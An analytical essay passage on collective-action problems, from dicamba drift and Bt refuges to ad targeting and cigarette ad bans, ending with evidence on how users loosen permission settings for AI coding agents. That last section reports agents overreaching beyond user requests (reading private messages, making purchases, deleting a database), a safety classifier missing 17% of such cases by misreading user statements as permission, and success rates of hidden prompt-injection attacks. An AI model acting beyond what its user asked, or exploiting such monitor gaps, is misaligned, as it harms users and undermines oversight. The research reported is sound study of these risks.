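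A federal appeals court struck down EPA's approvals for over-the-top use of dicamba in 2020, and a district court in Arizona cancelled the approvals of the three products then in use on 6 February 2024, as DTN's *EPA Green Lights OTT Dicamba Again* (2026) reports. EPA approved over-the-top use on cotton and soybeans again on 6 February 2026. The new approval covers only the 2026 and 2027 growing seasons, after which EPA says it will review the evidence and continue, change or end it.

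The new label halves the yearly maximum to one pound of dicamba an acre, in at most two sprayings. It also doubles the required dose of an additive that reduces evaporation. Farmers may not spray if the temperature will reach 95°F (35°C). If it will be between 85°F and 95°F, they may treat only half of their unsprayed land and must wait two days before treating the rest. They may spray only when the wind is between 3 and 10 miles an hour, and must leave the last 240 feet on the downwind side of a field unsprayed unless they take other precautions. EPA's summary of the restrictions lists temperature limits but no cut-off date.

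Farmers are also not allowed to spray when sensitive crops lie downwind. If states enforce this, a farmer who plants ordinary soybeans can limit when the neighbours spray. A farmer who gives up and buys tolerant seed removes that limit, much as Dan's tolerant seed frees Sue from the fine.

The approval may not last until 2027. It is the fourth since 2016, and opponents have challenged all four in court, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. In September 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, also sued for records on the role it says former industry lobbyists played in the decision.

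### Lawsuits over drift

A farmer with damaged soybeans could sue the neighbour, but herbicide vapour can come from several farms and leaves no sign of its source. In the Nebraska survey, only 7% of farmers who had seen damage reported it to the state, and their damaged areas were not clearly larger than those of farmers who did not report.

Farmers have had more success against the manufacturers. In 2020 a Missouri jury awarded Bader Farms, a peach grower, $265 million in its lawsuit against Monsanto and the chemical company BASF. The judge later cut this to $75 million. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the $15 million in compensation but ordered a new trial on the punitive damages. Bayer also agreed in 2020 to pay up to $400 million to settle other drift claims.

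Payments like these resemble the compensation in the Kansas State game, but they come years later, and a soybean grower has to choose seed every winter. A grower who doubts that the money will come still has a reason to buy seed for protection. Because the manufacturers pay, the neighbour who sprayed has little more reason to be careful, although the claims give manufacturers good reason to sell a less volatile product.

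Other farmers have sued Monsanto under competition law, arguing that the company knew fear of drift could drive rival seeds off the market. Bayer asked the court to dismiss that case. Hickman (2026) reports in *Analysis-Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups* that Bayer won a separate victory in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court restricted lawsuits over the company's failure to warn users that glyphosate might cause cancer. That ruling concerned warnings to users, not damage to a neighbour's crop.

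### Community schemes and compulsory refuges

Some schemes rely on neighbours' goodwill. DriftWatch, an online map that Purdue University launched in 2008, lets growers mark vulnerable crops and beehives so that people can check before they spray. It helps farmers who want to avoid causing damage and don't know what is growing nearby, but it doesn't stop a farmer like Sue from saving money by taking less care.

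Cotton growers have gone further against the boll weevil. This beetle flies from farm to farm, so a farmer who clears a field of weevils gains little unless the neighbours do the same. Growers in each region therefore voted on whether to eradicate it together, and once a vote passed, every grower had to take part and help pay. The programmes began with a trial in Virginia and North Carolina in 1978 and have since removed the weevil from nearly all American cotton land. Dicamba would be harder to settle by a vote, because many cotton farmers want to use it, whereas they all wanted to be rid of the weevil.

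To counter the pesticide treadmill, the EPA requires many growers of Bt maize to plant a refuge of ordinary maize nearby. Bt maize, which American farmers have been able to plant since 1996, produces its own insecticide. If farmers planted nothing else, the few insects that survived would mostly be resistant and would breed with each other. Susceptible insects can live in the refuge and then mate with the resistant ones. As long as resistance is recessive, most of the offspring still die when they eat Bt maize. For the early varieties, the refuge had to cover 20% of a grower's maize in the main maize-growing states and 50% in cotton regions.

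A refuge creates a prisoner's dilemma even if every farmer understands the biology. A farmer who plants one loses part of the crop in it to insects, while every farm in the area benefits because resistance develops more slowly. Each farmer would therefore do best by not planting a refuge while everyone else did.

Compliance fell as the technology spread. The consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest compiled the seed industry's surveys in *Complacency on the Farm* (2009). Roughly nine in ten growers met the size requirement in the mid-2000s, but by 2008 only about 70% to 80% did, depending on the type of maize. Growers reported their own compliance, so the actual rates may have been lower. Seed companies were supposed to stop selling Bt maize to growers who repeatedly broke the rules, but had little commercial reason to look for violations.

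In 2010 EPA began to approve bags of Bt seed to which the company had already added ordinary seed, usually 5% or 10% of the total. Farmers who plant these mixtures in the main maize-growing states comply automatically. The drawback is that caterpillars can crawl between ordinary and Bt plants and swallow a dose too small to kill those that are only partly resistant.

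## Advertisers and targeting settings

Online sellers take customers from each other much more directly than soybean farmers do. A shoe shop can pay Facebook or Google to show its ads to people who are about to buy shoes. Some of those people would otherwise have bought from a rival, and others would have bought nothing. If most of the resulting sales are taken from rivals, sellers might all earn more under a rule that made everyone target less.

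### What an advertiser sets

An advertiser can target people by age, location, interests or past purchases, and can also exclude people. AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) examined ads that major brands ran on the social network X between September 2023 and May 2025. It found that Dell had targeted users by their interest in particular medicines, sexual orientation and faith, and that TotalEnergies, an oil company, had excluded users interested in Green politicians and environmental activists.

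Advertisers also choose which sites, videos or topics their ads must avoid. A loose setting reaches more people for the same money, but an ad for nappies may then appear beside a violent video and help to pay for it. A very strict setting can cost news sites income if it keeps ads off every page that mentions a war.

An advertiser's broadest choice is how much to leave to the platform. With Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+, the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, pictures and text, and the platform's AI largely decides who sees the ad, where it appears and how much to bid.

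Even in an ordinary campaign on Facebook or Instagram, the advertiser usually leaves the bidding to Meta, which owns both platforms. Imana, Shen and colleagues explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) that Meta runs an auction whenever it can show someone an ad. Each ad's score is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, plus a rating of the ad's quality. Meta's software controls all three numbers, and the advertiser doesn't see them.

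| Setting | Aggressive choice | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Target or exclude people by traits such as health or religion | The people profiled, and rivals who lose sales |
| Sites and content | Allow ads almost anywhere | The advertiser, whose reputation may suffer, and people hurt by content the ads pay for |
| Automation | Let the platform pick the audience and the bids | The advertiser, if the money buys little, and people who never see an ad for a job or a home |

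Most of the harm to privacy falls on people outside the market, which could justify a limit on targeting whatever sellers want.

### An example with two shoe shops

Suppose two shoe shops each earn 500 a month when neither targets its ads. Targeting costs a shop 50 and moves 100 in earnings from a rival that doesn't target. If only one shop targets, it earns 550 and the other earns 400. If both do, the transfers cancel and each earns 450. As in any prisoner's dilemma, each shop earns more by targeting whatever the other does, so both target and earn less than if neither had.

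This assumes that targeting creates no new sales. Suppose it also brings each shop a profit of 30 from people who would otherwise have bought no shoes. Each shop then ends up with 480, which is still less than 500. If that profit is 80 instead, each ends up with 530 and neither would want a limit. The dilemma disappears once the profit from new sales exceeds 50, the cost of targeting.

The new customers have to be new to the whole market. If they would otherwise have gone to a department store, the two shops are taking customers from the store, which then has a reason to start targeting too.

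### Does targeting create new sales?

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment inside Meta's advertising system to measure what sellers would lose without off-site data, which records what people do on other companies' websites and apps. Many sellers' websites include a "pixel", code that reports purchases to Meta. Meta's software uses this data to predict who will buy next. Without it, the software could still predict who will click on an ad, because clicks happen on Meta's own platforms.

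The experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers in 161 countries. For each one, Wernerfelt and colleagues withheld the usual ads from a random group of users to measure how many purchases the ads caused. They then did the same for a small share of traffic on which Meta's software optimized for clicks instead of purchases. The median cost of gaining a customer who wouldn't otherwise have bought from the advertiser rose 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, and small advertisers lost the most.

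These customers were new to the advertiser but not necessarily to the market. When the experiment withheld an ad, the user saw the ad that had come second in the auction. If that ad was for a rival's shoes, the first ad may have taken some of its customers from the rival. The experiment also affected too little traffic to change ad prices or other sellers' behaviour. It therefore estimates what a seller would lose if it alone gave up the data, and that loss combines the real gain from the data with sales taken from rivals. One of the four researchers works for Meta, which benefits if people believe the data are valuable, although the randomised design makes the main result hard to dismiss.

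Apple came closer to imposing a common limit. On 25 April 2021 it began to roll out an iPhone prompt that asked users whether each app could track them across other companies' apps and websites. About 80–85% of people who saw it said no. Meta could then no longer connect many purchases to the ads that led to them.

*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects using website records from 1,801 online sellers and advertising data from another 2,442. Among Meta ads from the same sellers, the share of viewers who clicked fell by 37% for ads aimed at purchases, relative to ads aimed at clicks, which didn't need the lost data. Sellers who had relied heavily on Meta moved about 5 percentage points of their advertising budgets to Google.

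They then compared the revenue of sellers who had relied more on Meta with that of sellers who had relied less. In the published version, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, revenue at the more dependent sellers fell 8% to 40% relative to the others, depending on the method. Smaller sellers bore most of the loss. In the draft, orders from new customers fell about 28%, while orders from returning customers showed no clear change.

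A relative loss can exaggerate the loss to sellers as a whole. Suppose two groups of sellers each have revenue of 100, and then customers who spend 10 move from the first group to the second. The first group's revenue falls by 18% relative to the second's (90 compared with 110), but total revenue doesn't change. The comparison after Apple's prompt would show a similar relative loss whether people stopped buying or bought from someone else.

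Apple's prompt also differed from the limit in the shoe example in two ways. It didn't affect all sellers equally, because it hurt ads on Meta more than ads on Google. It also made ads less effective without stopping sellers from paying for them, so sellers didn't save the 50 as they did in the example.

Both studies suggest how sellers would vote on a common limit. Small sellers would probably vote against it because they use targeting to find people who have never heard of them. Larger sellers might vote for it or not care. In Aridor and colleagues' draft, large sellers who depended on Meta did no worse after the prompt than other large sellers.

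The results of automated campaigns are even harder to interpret. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, Meta's AI tools increased conversions (purchases or other actions the seller wants) by 7% for the advertisers who used them. That count can include people who would have bought anyway and customers taken from rivals, so the profit from new sales may have risen by much less. Growth in a new type of campaign can also be misleading. When Google launched Performance Max in November 2021, advertisers moved money into it from other Google products. Aridor and colleagues ended their comparison of those products in October to avoid this distortion.

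### Did cigarette makers gain from an advertising ban?

In January 1971 the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, which had carried about 70% of the industry's advertising messages. The ban applied to every cigarette maker at once, so economists have used it to test whether rivals gain from a common limit.

The cigarette industry looked like a good candidate for a dilemma. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban. If that is right, the companies were mostly paying to take smokers from each other. In a theoretical paper, the economist Motta shows that the less advertising expands the market, the more likely a ban is to raise profits.

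*The impact of advertising regulation on industry* reports that spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. In the paper's model of competition over time, 74% of the later increase comes from the dynamics of the industry and 26% from learning. The companies moved first into print, and by the 1980s they marketed mainly through payments to retailers and discount coupons. The shoe shops could do the same. If a rule stopped them from targeting, and each then spent 50 on coupons that would win 100 from a shop without coupons, both would be back at 450.

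Economists disagree about whether the ban on cigarette TV advertising raised the industry's profits. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, concluded that the ban reduced competition between the companies. According to Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, Eckard also found that industry profits rose significantly, and a 1988 study of share prices by Mitchell and Mulherin reached a similar conclusion. But two later studies of share prices, by Johnson and colleagues in 1991 and Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, found no such gain. Wooster and Gallet (2005) estimated that the industry lost about $1.5 billion from all the antismoking policies of 1964 to 1971, not just the ban.

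Iwasaki and Tremblay estimated how close the cigarette industry came each year from 1963 to 2002 to the cheapest mix of labour, capital, materials and marketing. The mix generally improved under the marketing restrictions, which include the broadcast ban and a 1998 settlement with 46 states. They infer that the rules helped the companies by holding back wasteful advertising, but acknowledge that this test is indirect. A direct test would require observing a company advertise more while its rivals kept to the level that was best for all of them, and companies rarely keep to that level.

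Even if profits did rise, something other than escaping a dilemma may have been the cause. A 1979 article from the Cato Institute points out that antismoking ads left the air at the same time as the cigarette ads, which may have helped sales. Smokers also switched brands less after the ban, according to *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986), so new brands were less of a threat to established ones. But the same study found that smokers became more sensitive to price, which would tend to reduce profits.

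I would not carry the result over to online sellers without other evidence.

 A few large companies sold cigarettes mostly to people who already smoked, while many small online shops advertise to find their first customers.

### Housing, job and credit ads on Meta

Two American legal settlements limited targeting. After the first, with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, Meta stopped letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit choose their audience by age, gender or postcode. Advertisers could still ask Meta's software to find people similar to their existing customers. Imana and colleagues cite a later audit which found that the software's audiences were still demographically skewed, even in the version Meta had adapted for these ads.

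The second settlement, with the US Department of Justice in 2022, therefore dealt with who actually sees housing ads. Meta compares the mix of people who see an ad with the mix of people who could have seen it. If men should receive 50% of an ad's impressions (the times it appears on a screen) but receive only 40%, the gap is 10%. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the gap for gender to 10% or less on 91.7% of ads, and the gap for race to 10% or less on 81%. It does this by automatically adjusting the advertiser's bids for different users.

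Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each ad twice, with and without a housing label. They used ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was above 10% for every unlabelled ad and below 10% for every labelled one. Across all 36 pairs, however, the labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people at a lower cost, so the rule doesn't make the extra expense unavoidable.

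Meta applies the same system to all housing advertisers, so complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to another. They still bid for attention against sellers of other products, whose ads the system doesn't adjust.

The settlement also leaves Meta some easy ways to comply. It counts impressions, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as balanced. It lets Meta miss the race target on 19% of ads, and those could be the largest ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta has used either one.

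Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement's targets don't cover, and it seems to have much less effect there. The audience for the hair product ad was 60–65% Black when the ad had no label, 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, and about 44% when it was labelled as a housing ad. This test used one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the binding target made a difference.

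### The European Union's bans

The EU's Digital Services Act restricts ads targeted by profiling, which means using data about people to predict things such as their interests. Online platforms may not show these ads to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, and they may not base the ads on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, for users of any age. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that these bans apply only to online platforms, which leaves out many other websites that carry ads.

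Some platforms responded by removing an option for every advertiser. LinkedIn had let advertisers target people by their group memberships, which can reveal their politics or ethnic origin. After campaigners complained and the European Commission asked for information, LinkedIn announced in June 2024 that it had switched the option off throughout the EU, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes a platform that stopped showing any ads to users it had identified as minors.

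Other advertisers kept using sensitive traits. Much of the targeting that AI Forensics found on X happened after the bans took effect, and nine civil society organisations filed a complaint about it in July 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported. X may not be the worst offender. Its public record of ads lists the keywords advertisers used, while Meta's gives only basic demographic information, so outsiders can't check Meta's advertisers in the same way.

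Commercial posts can also reach minors because the law defines an advertisement as content that someone pays the platform to promote, which leaves out posts by influencers whom brands pay directly. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, measured the effect on TikTok with six automated accounts, three posing as minors and three as adults with the same interests. TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos over ten days. The account posing as a 17-year-old interested in fitness received no ads bought through TikTok's advertising system, while the matching adult account received 301. But the three teenage accounts received 237 other commercial posts, nearly all without the required label, and 217 of these posts matched the account's interest.

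The audit has no data from before the ban, so it can't show that brands moved their money to influencers to get around the ban. The match need not reflect any advertiser's choice, because TikTok shows more gaming videos to people who watch them, and some of those videos promote products. The result for the teenagers is still much the same as targeting.

### Do rivals or platforms drive the settings?

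The Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that competition can make privacy worse. It cites a figure from the UK competition authority that websites and apps make about 70% less advertising revenue when they give up ads based on personal data. A company that respects its users' privacy therefore falls behind. On this view, a new rival to TikTok would also have a reason to collect people's data, and only privacy law could change that.

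This argument applies mainly to websites and platforms competing for advertisers' money, not to sellers competing for customers. Sellers may have little say, because Meta's software sets their bids, and decisions by Apple and LinkedIn changed what thousands of them could do, whatever their rivals were doing. Google, Meta and Amazon together took 51.9% of advertising spending outside China in 2023, up from 33.8% in 2019. Platforms also profit from competition between sellers, because the 100 that the two shoe shops spend on targeting is revenue for the platform.

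Platforms can also tighten settings for their own reasons. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* warns that privacy limits set by private companies may be anticompetitive, since sellers had no good substitute when Meta's ads became less effective. According to the University of Hamburg Business School, the French competition authority has used Aridor and colleagues' findings to reject Apple's argument that its tracking prompt did not hurt advertisers.

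The case for blaming platforms is strongest for bidding and automated campaigns, where sellers control little beyond the budget. It is weaker for personal data, because advertisers on X chose the keywords themselves. But competition doesn't explain all of those choices, since TotalEnergies would be unlikely to win customers from another oil company by hiding its ads from people who follow Green politicians.

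The evidence of rivalry would be stronger if sellers started using a kind of personal data soon after a close competitor did, while the platform's options stayed the same. X's record of keywords could in principle show this, but X did not give AI Forensics the automated access needed to study many advertisers.

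## What users of AI choose now, and how to find the cause

Companies that sell coding agents can see which permission modes their customers use, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their records. Many users let agents act without asking for approval. The records contain much less evidence about why users choose this, and competition is one of several possible reasons.

### Permission settings in use

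Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, which cover Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had changed the setting themselves.

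Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approval may also go wrong more often and need more interruptions. The comparison also doesn't separate people who relaxed with practice from those who were relaxed from the start. The relaxed users may have kept going long enough to reach 750 sessions while nervous users quit.

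Anthropic reports that by August 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks. This figure can't be compared directly with those from February, which measured auto-approval by level of experience. Other users loosen the settings one rule at a time. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking them first. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, allows any Python program to run, including one that deletes files.

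OpenAI's figures for Codex are less detailed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI ran under Auto-review, a mode in which a second agent decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and 3 did so under Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent requests push users towards Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, but they don't give the share of customers who use Full Access.

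OpenAI's own staff can't make that choice, because the company enforces the sandbox through settings that it says users cannot override (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has strong commercial rivals and still forbids the loosest setting, so competition evidently doesn't always push a firm that far. But OpenAI also sells Codex, so an accident at OpenAI would embarrass it more than a similar accident would embarrass most users.

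*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use various agents and suggests that approval is often a formality. In the survey, conducted in August and September 2026, about 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code. For specific kinds of action, it was 36% for access to the internet and outside services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. A firm can therefore check every line of finished code and still have little control over what its agents do while writing it.

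### What companies say about their own agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. About 70% said their organisation now lets AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Three quarters had seen at least one security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year.

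The sponsor was probably Illumio, since one of its vice-presidents supplies the article's commentary. Illumio sells security software, so it gains when managers worry about their safeguards. The 70% figure is also ambiguous, because a firm that replaced human approval with a good automatic check would count towards it. The 62% figure is more worrying. It is consistent with firms rushing to keep up with rivals, but equally consistent with impatience. The vice-president, Raghu Nandakumara, blames the difficulty of defining what a new agent should be allowed to do, and a reluctance to disrupt workflows that have become useful.

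Other surveys by security companies have mixed results. In Rubrik's survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, 86% expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year (Lagonsin, 2026, *Rubrik survey warns of AI agents outpacing security*). But in a survey of 250 senior security professionals for Apono, most said they were slowing agentic AI projects down (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*). Both could be accurate, since a security chief may be trying to slow a project that the rest of the company is speeding up.

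### Whether asking for approval is safer

Any claim that competition makes users less safe depends on which setting is riskier. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but Anthropic didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. The dangerous commands didn't run even when testers approved them.

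| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a firm had required both the human tester and the classifier to approve each command, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, because it was about to make auto mode the default and it benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. The commands in the task were also plainly dangerous, which suited the classifier. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss for these reasons alone.

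People did much better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 Americans who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of this overreach. Some of what they allowed was harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% let the agent do.

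The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the requests were improper, the descriptions were in plain language and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones, and they got worse as the session went on. An engineer on a long project is usually in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers. Firms can therefore expect human approval to work better when requests are few and readable.

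A cautious-looking setting can also fail because of how people use it. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and 81% of their choices were "ask". When the agent asked about an improper action, they approved it two times out of three. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who were asked to approve every action.

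Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This doesn't by itself show that auto mode is safer, because the shares also depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, and the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The shares would then be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own modes, perhaps partly based on how risky the work was.

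The best evidence against auto mode comes from Anthropic's own *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It reports a test of the mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. With help from the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier against simulated attacks, and its miss rate on those fell from 12% to 7%.

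Neither auto mode nor bypass mode routinely asks the user for approval, but auto mode has several protections that bypass mode lacks. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the current project freely, but most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, manual approval returns. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest rules, such as the one that allows every Python command.

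The risk that bypass mode adds depends on the model. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to hide hostile instructions in material that agents read. These attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's newest models in bypass mode, and none of 720 succeeded in auto mode. They succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Full Access and about 6% of the time under Auto-review, which OpenAI later updated. Accidents can also happen without an attacker, such as when an agent deletes the wrong database.

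For a firm that moves from careless manual approval to auto mode, *h* may therefore be negative. If so, there is no dilemma unless the change harms other firms. The move to bypass mode is more likely to create one. A researcher who counted every session without approval requests as aggressive would not distinguish between the two moves.

### What 25% more code changes could mean

Time saved is the simplest explanation for the extra pull requests that Anthropic reports among business customers using auto mode. To produce 25% more in the same day, an engineer would need to finish the old amount in 80% of the time, which saves 96 minutes in eight hours. At 100 approval requests a day, each request would have to take up almost a minute. That is possible if the agent often sits idle while the engineer is doing something else.

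A comparison with Microsoft suggests that selection accounts for part of the figure. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and estimated that those who took up a command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Dropping the approval requests probably adds less than adopting such an agent in the first place, although Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools and the two groups of users may differ.

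Skill is one likely source of selection. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well users understood the task. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice's. Sessions with at least intermediate expertise also ended in confirmed success about twice as often as novice sessions. A skilled team might therefore both give its agents more freedom and ship more code, even if the freedom contributed nothing. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the analytics newsletter jellyfishresearch, finds that agents produce the most code on long tasks with little human supervision, but skill could explain that result too.

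If selection favours skilled teams, 25% is too high an estimate of how much auto mode adds to output. Even an accurate figure for pull requests wouldn't give the real gain in money, *r*, because, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out, a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. If clients don't want more software, firms gain only the hours they save on the same contracts.

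We can learn almost nothing about the transfer, *t*, from the figure, because a pull request doesn't show whether the client would otherwise have gone to a rival. To measure the real gain, a large firm could assign auto mode to some teams at random and compare the hours each team needs for similar internal work.

### Faster driving with no customers to win

Tesla's driving profiles can help separate the effect of rivalry from ordinary impatience, because commuters don't compete for customers. If many of them choose fast profiles such as Mad Max, people will accept risk for convenience without commercial pressure. The share of commuters who use each profile would be a useful baseline for comparison with software firms' choices, although drivers also risk injury and a fine.

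American regulators have been investigating the driver-assistance system as a whole. *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (Sina, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas in October 2025, after cars using the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. A preliminary evaluation can lead to a recall, but it does not itself restrict any profile. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings on three more deaths in crashes with one of Tesla's systems switched on. The government has redacted parts of these records, and a system that was on during a crash did not necessarily cause it.

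Tesla's Robotaxis carry paying passengers, and a taxi company can win customers with faster trips, so it has a commercial motive to speed that a commuter lacks. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition, concerning about 1,000 vehicles, which claims that Robotaxis speed in active school zones. But the claim is only an allegation, and a fault in recognising school zones would produce the same behaviour.

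### Other reasons for looser settings

Users mention trust and tiredness much more often than they mention rivals. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a similar share said they paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable. Trust and tiredness are easy to confuse. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, which could be justified trust or just a habit of clicking "yes". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight.

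Convenience alone may lead users to choose less safe settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 of which involved users who had allowed all actions without prompts. These users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. The 80 cases are about 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. So the reports don't show that such sessions go wrong unusually often, though the comparison is limited because the two figures cover different sets of users and people don't report every accident.

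People could also be giving agents more freedom because models have improved. The longest uninterrupted runs in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. If better models were the only cause, run length should have jumped with each new model, but Anthropic found that it grew smoothly across releases. Run length is an imperfect guide to permission settings, however, because a user may approve a long plan once or give the agent a larger task.

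Vendors' defaults complicate matters further. Since August, a session in auto mode may mean only that nobody opened the settings.

Colleagues influence each other too. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, more than tripled when over a quarter of the people under their manager's manager had recently used it. If their own manager used it, the odds rose by 82%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers in the same week and the same division, which rules out some other explanations, but engineers with similar work might still adopt the same tool independently. Whatever the cause, these engineers all worked for Microsoft, so a tool can spread quickly among people who don't compete for customers.

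Some evidence does suggest competitive pressure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and the "others" may be colleagues rather than rival firms. One of Salerno's interviewees described having three hours to deliver something and not reading any of the agent's work. Pressure from rivals could lead to a deadline like that, but managers set tight deadlines for many reasons.

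About 31% of respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. This is some evidence against competition as the main cause of loose settings, because competition should make people less careful at work, where their employers have rivals. The comparison isn't decisive, because a mistake at work usually does more harm, which gives people another reason to be careful there.

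These explanations make different predictions about what a firm will do after a direct rival loosens its settings.

| Cause | Current evidence | Expected response to a rival's change |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Experienced users approve automatically more often | None |
| Fatigue | Testers refuse fewer commands late in a session | None |
| Convenience | Users turn off prompts to avoid hundreds of questions | None |
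| Vendor's default | Auto mode became the default in August 2026 | None; settings move on the vendor's date |
| Better models | Longer runs, but no jumps at model releases | None; settings move after a release |
| Imitation | Microsoft engineers adopt what colleagues use | Similar among all firms in contact, rivals or not |
| Competition | Weak link between pressure and careless approval | Strongest among firms that lose business to the rival |

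### A study that could separate competition from other causes

Laboratory experiments can control who faces a rival, but measuring how much rivalry matters in a real market requires field data. A vendor's log of permission modes is the natural source. An outside researcher could work with the vendor and publish only totals, so that no firm learned a competitor's settings. Public tenders often list the bidders, so they would show which software firms compete directly.

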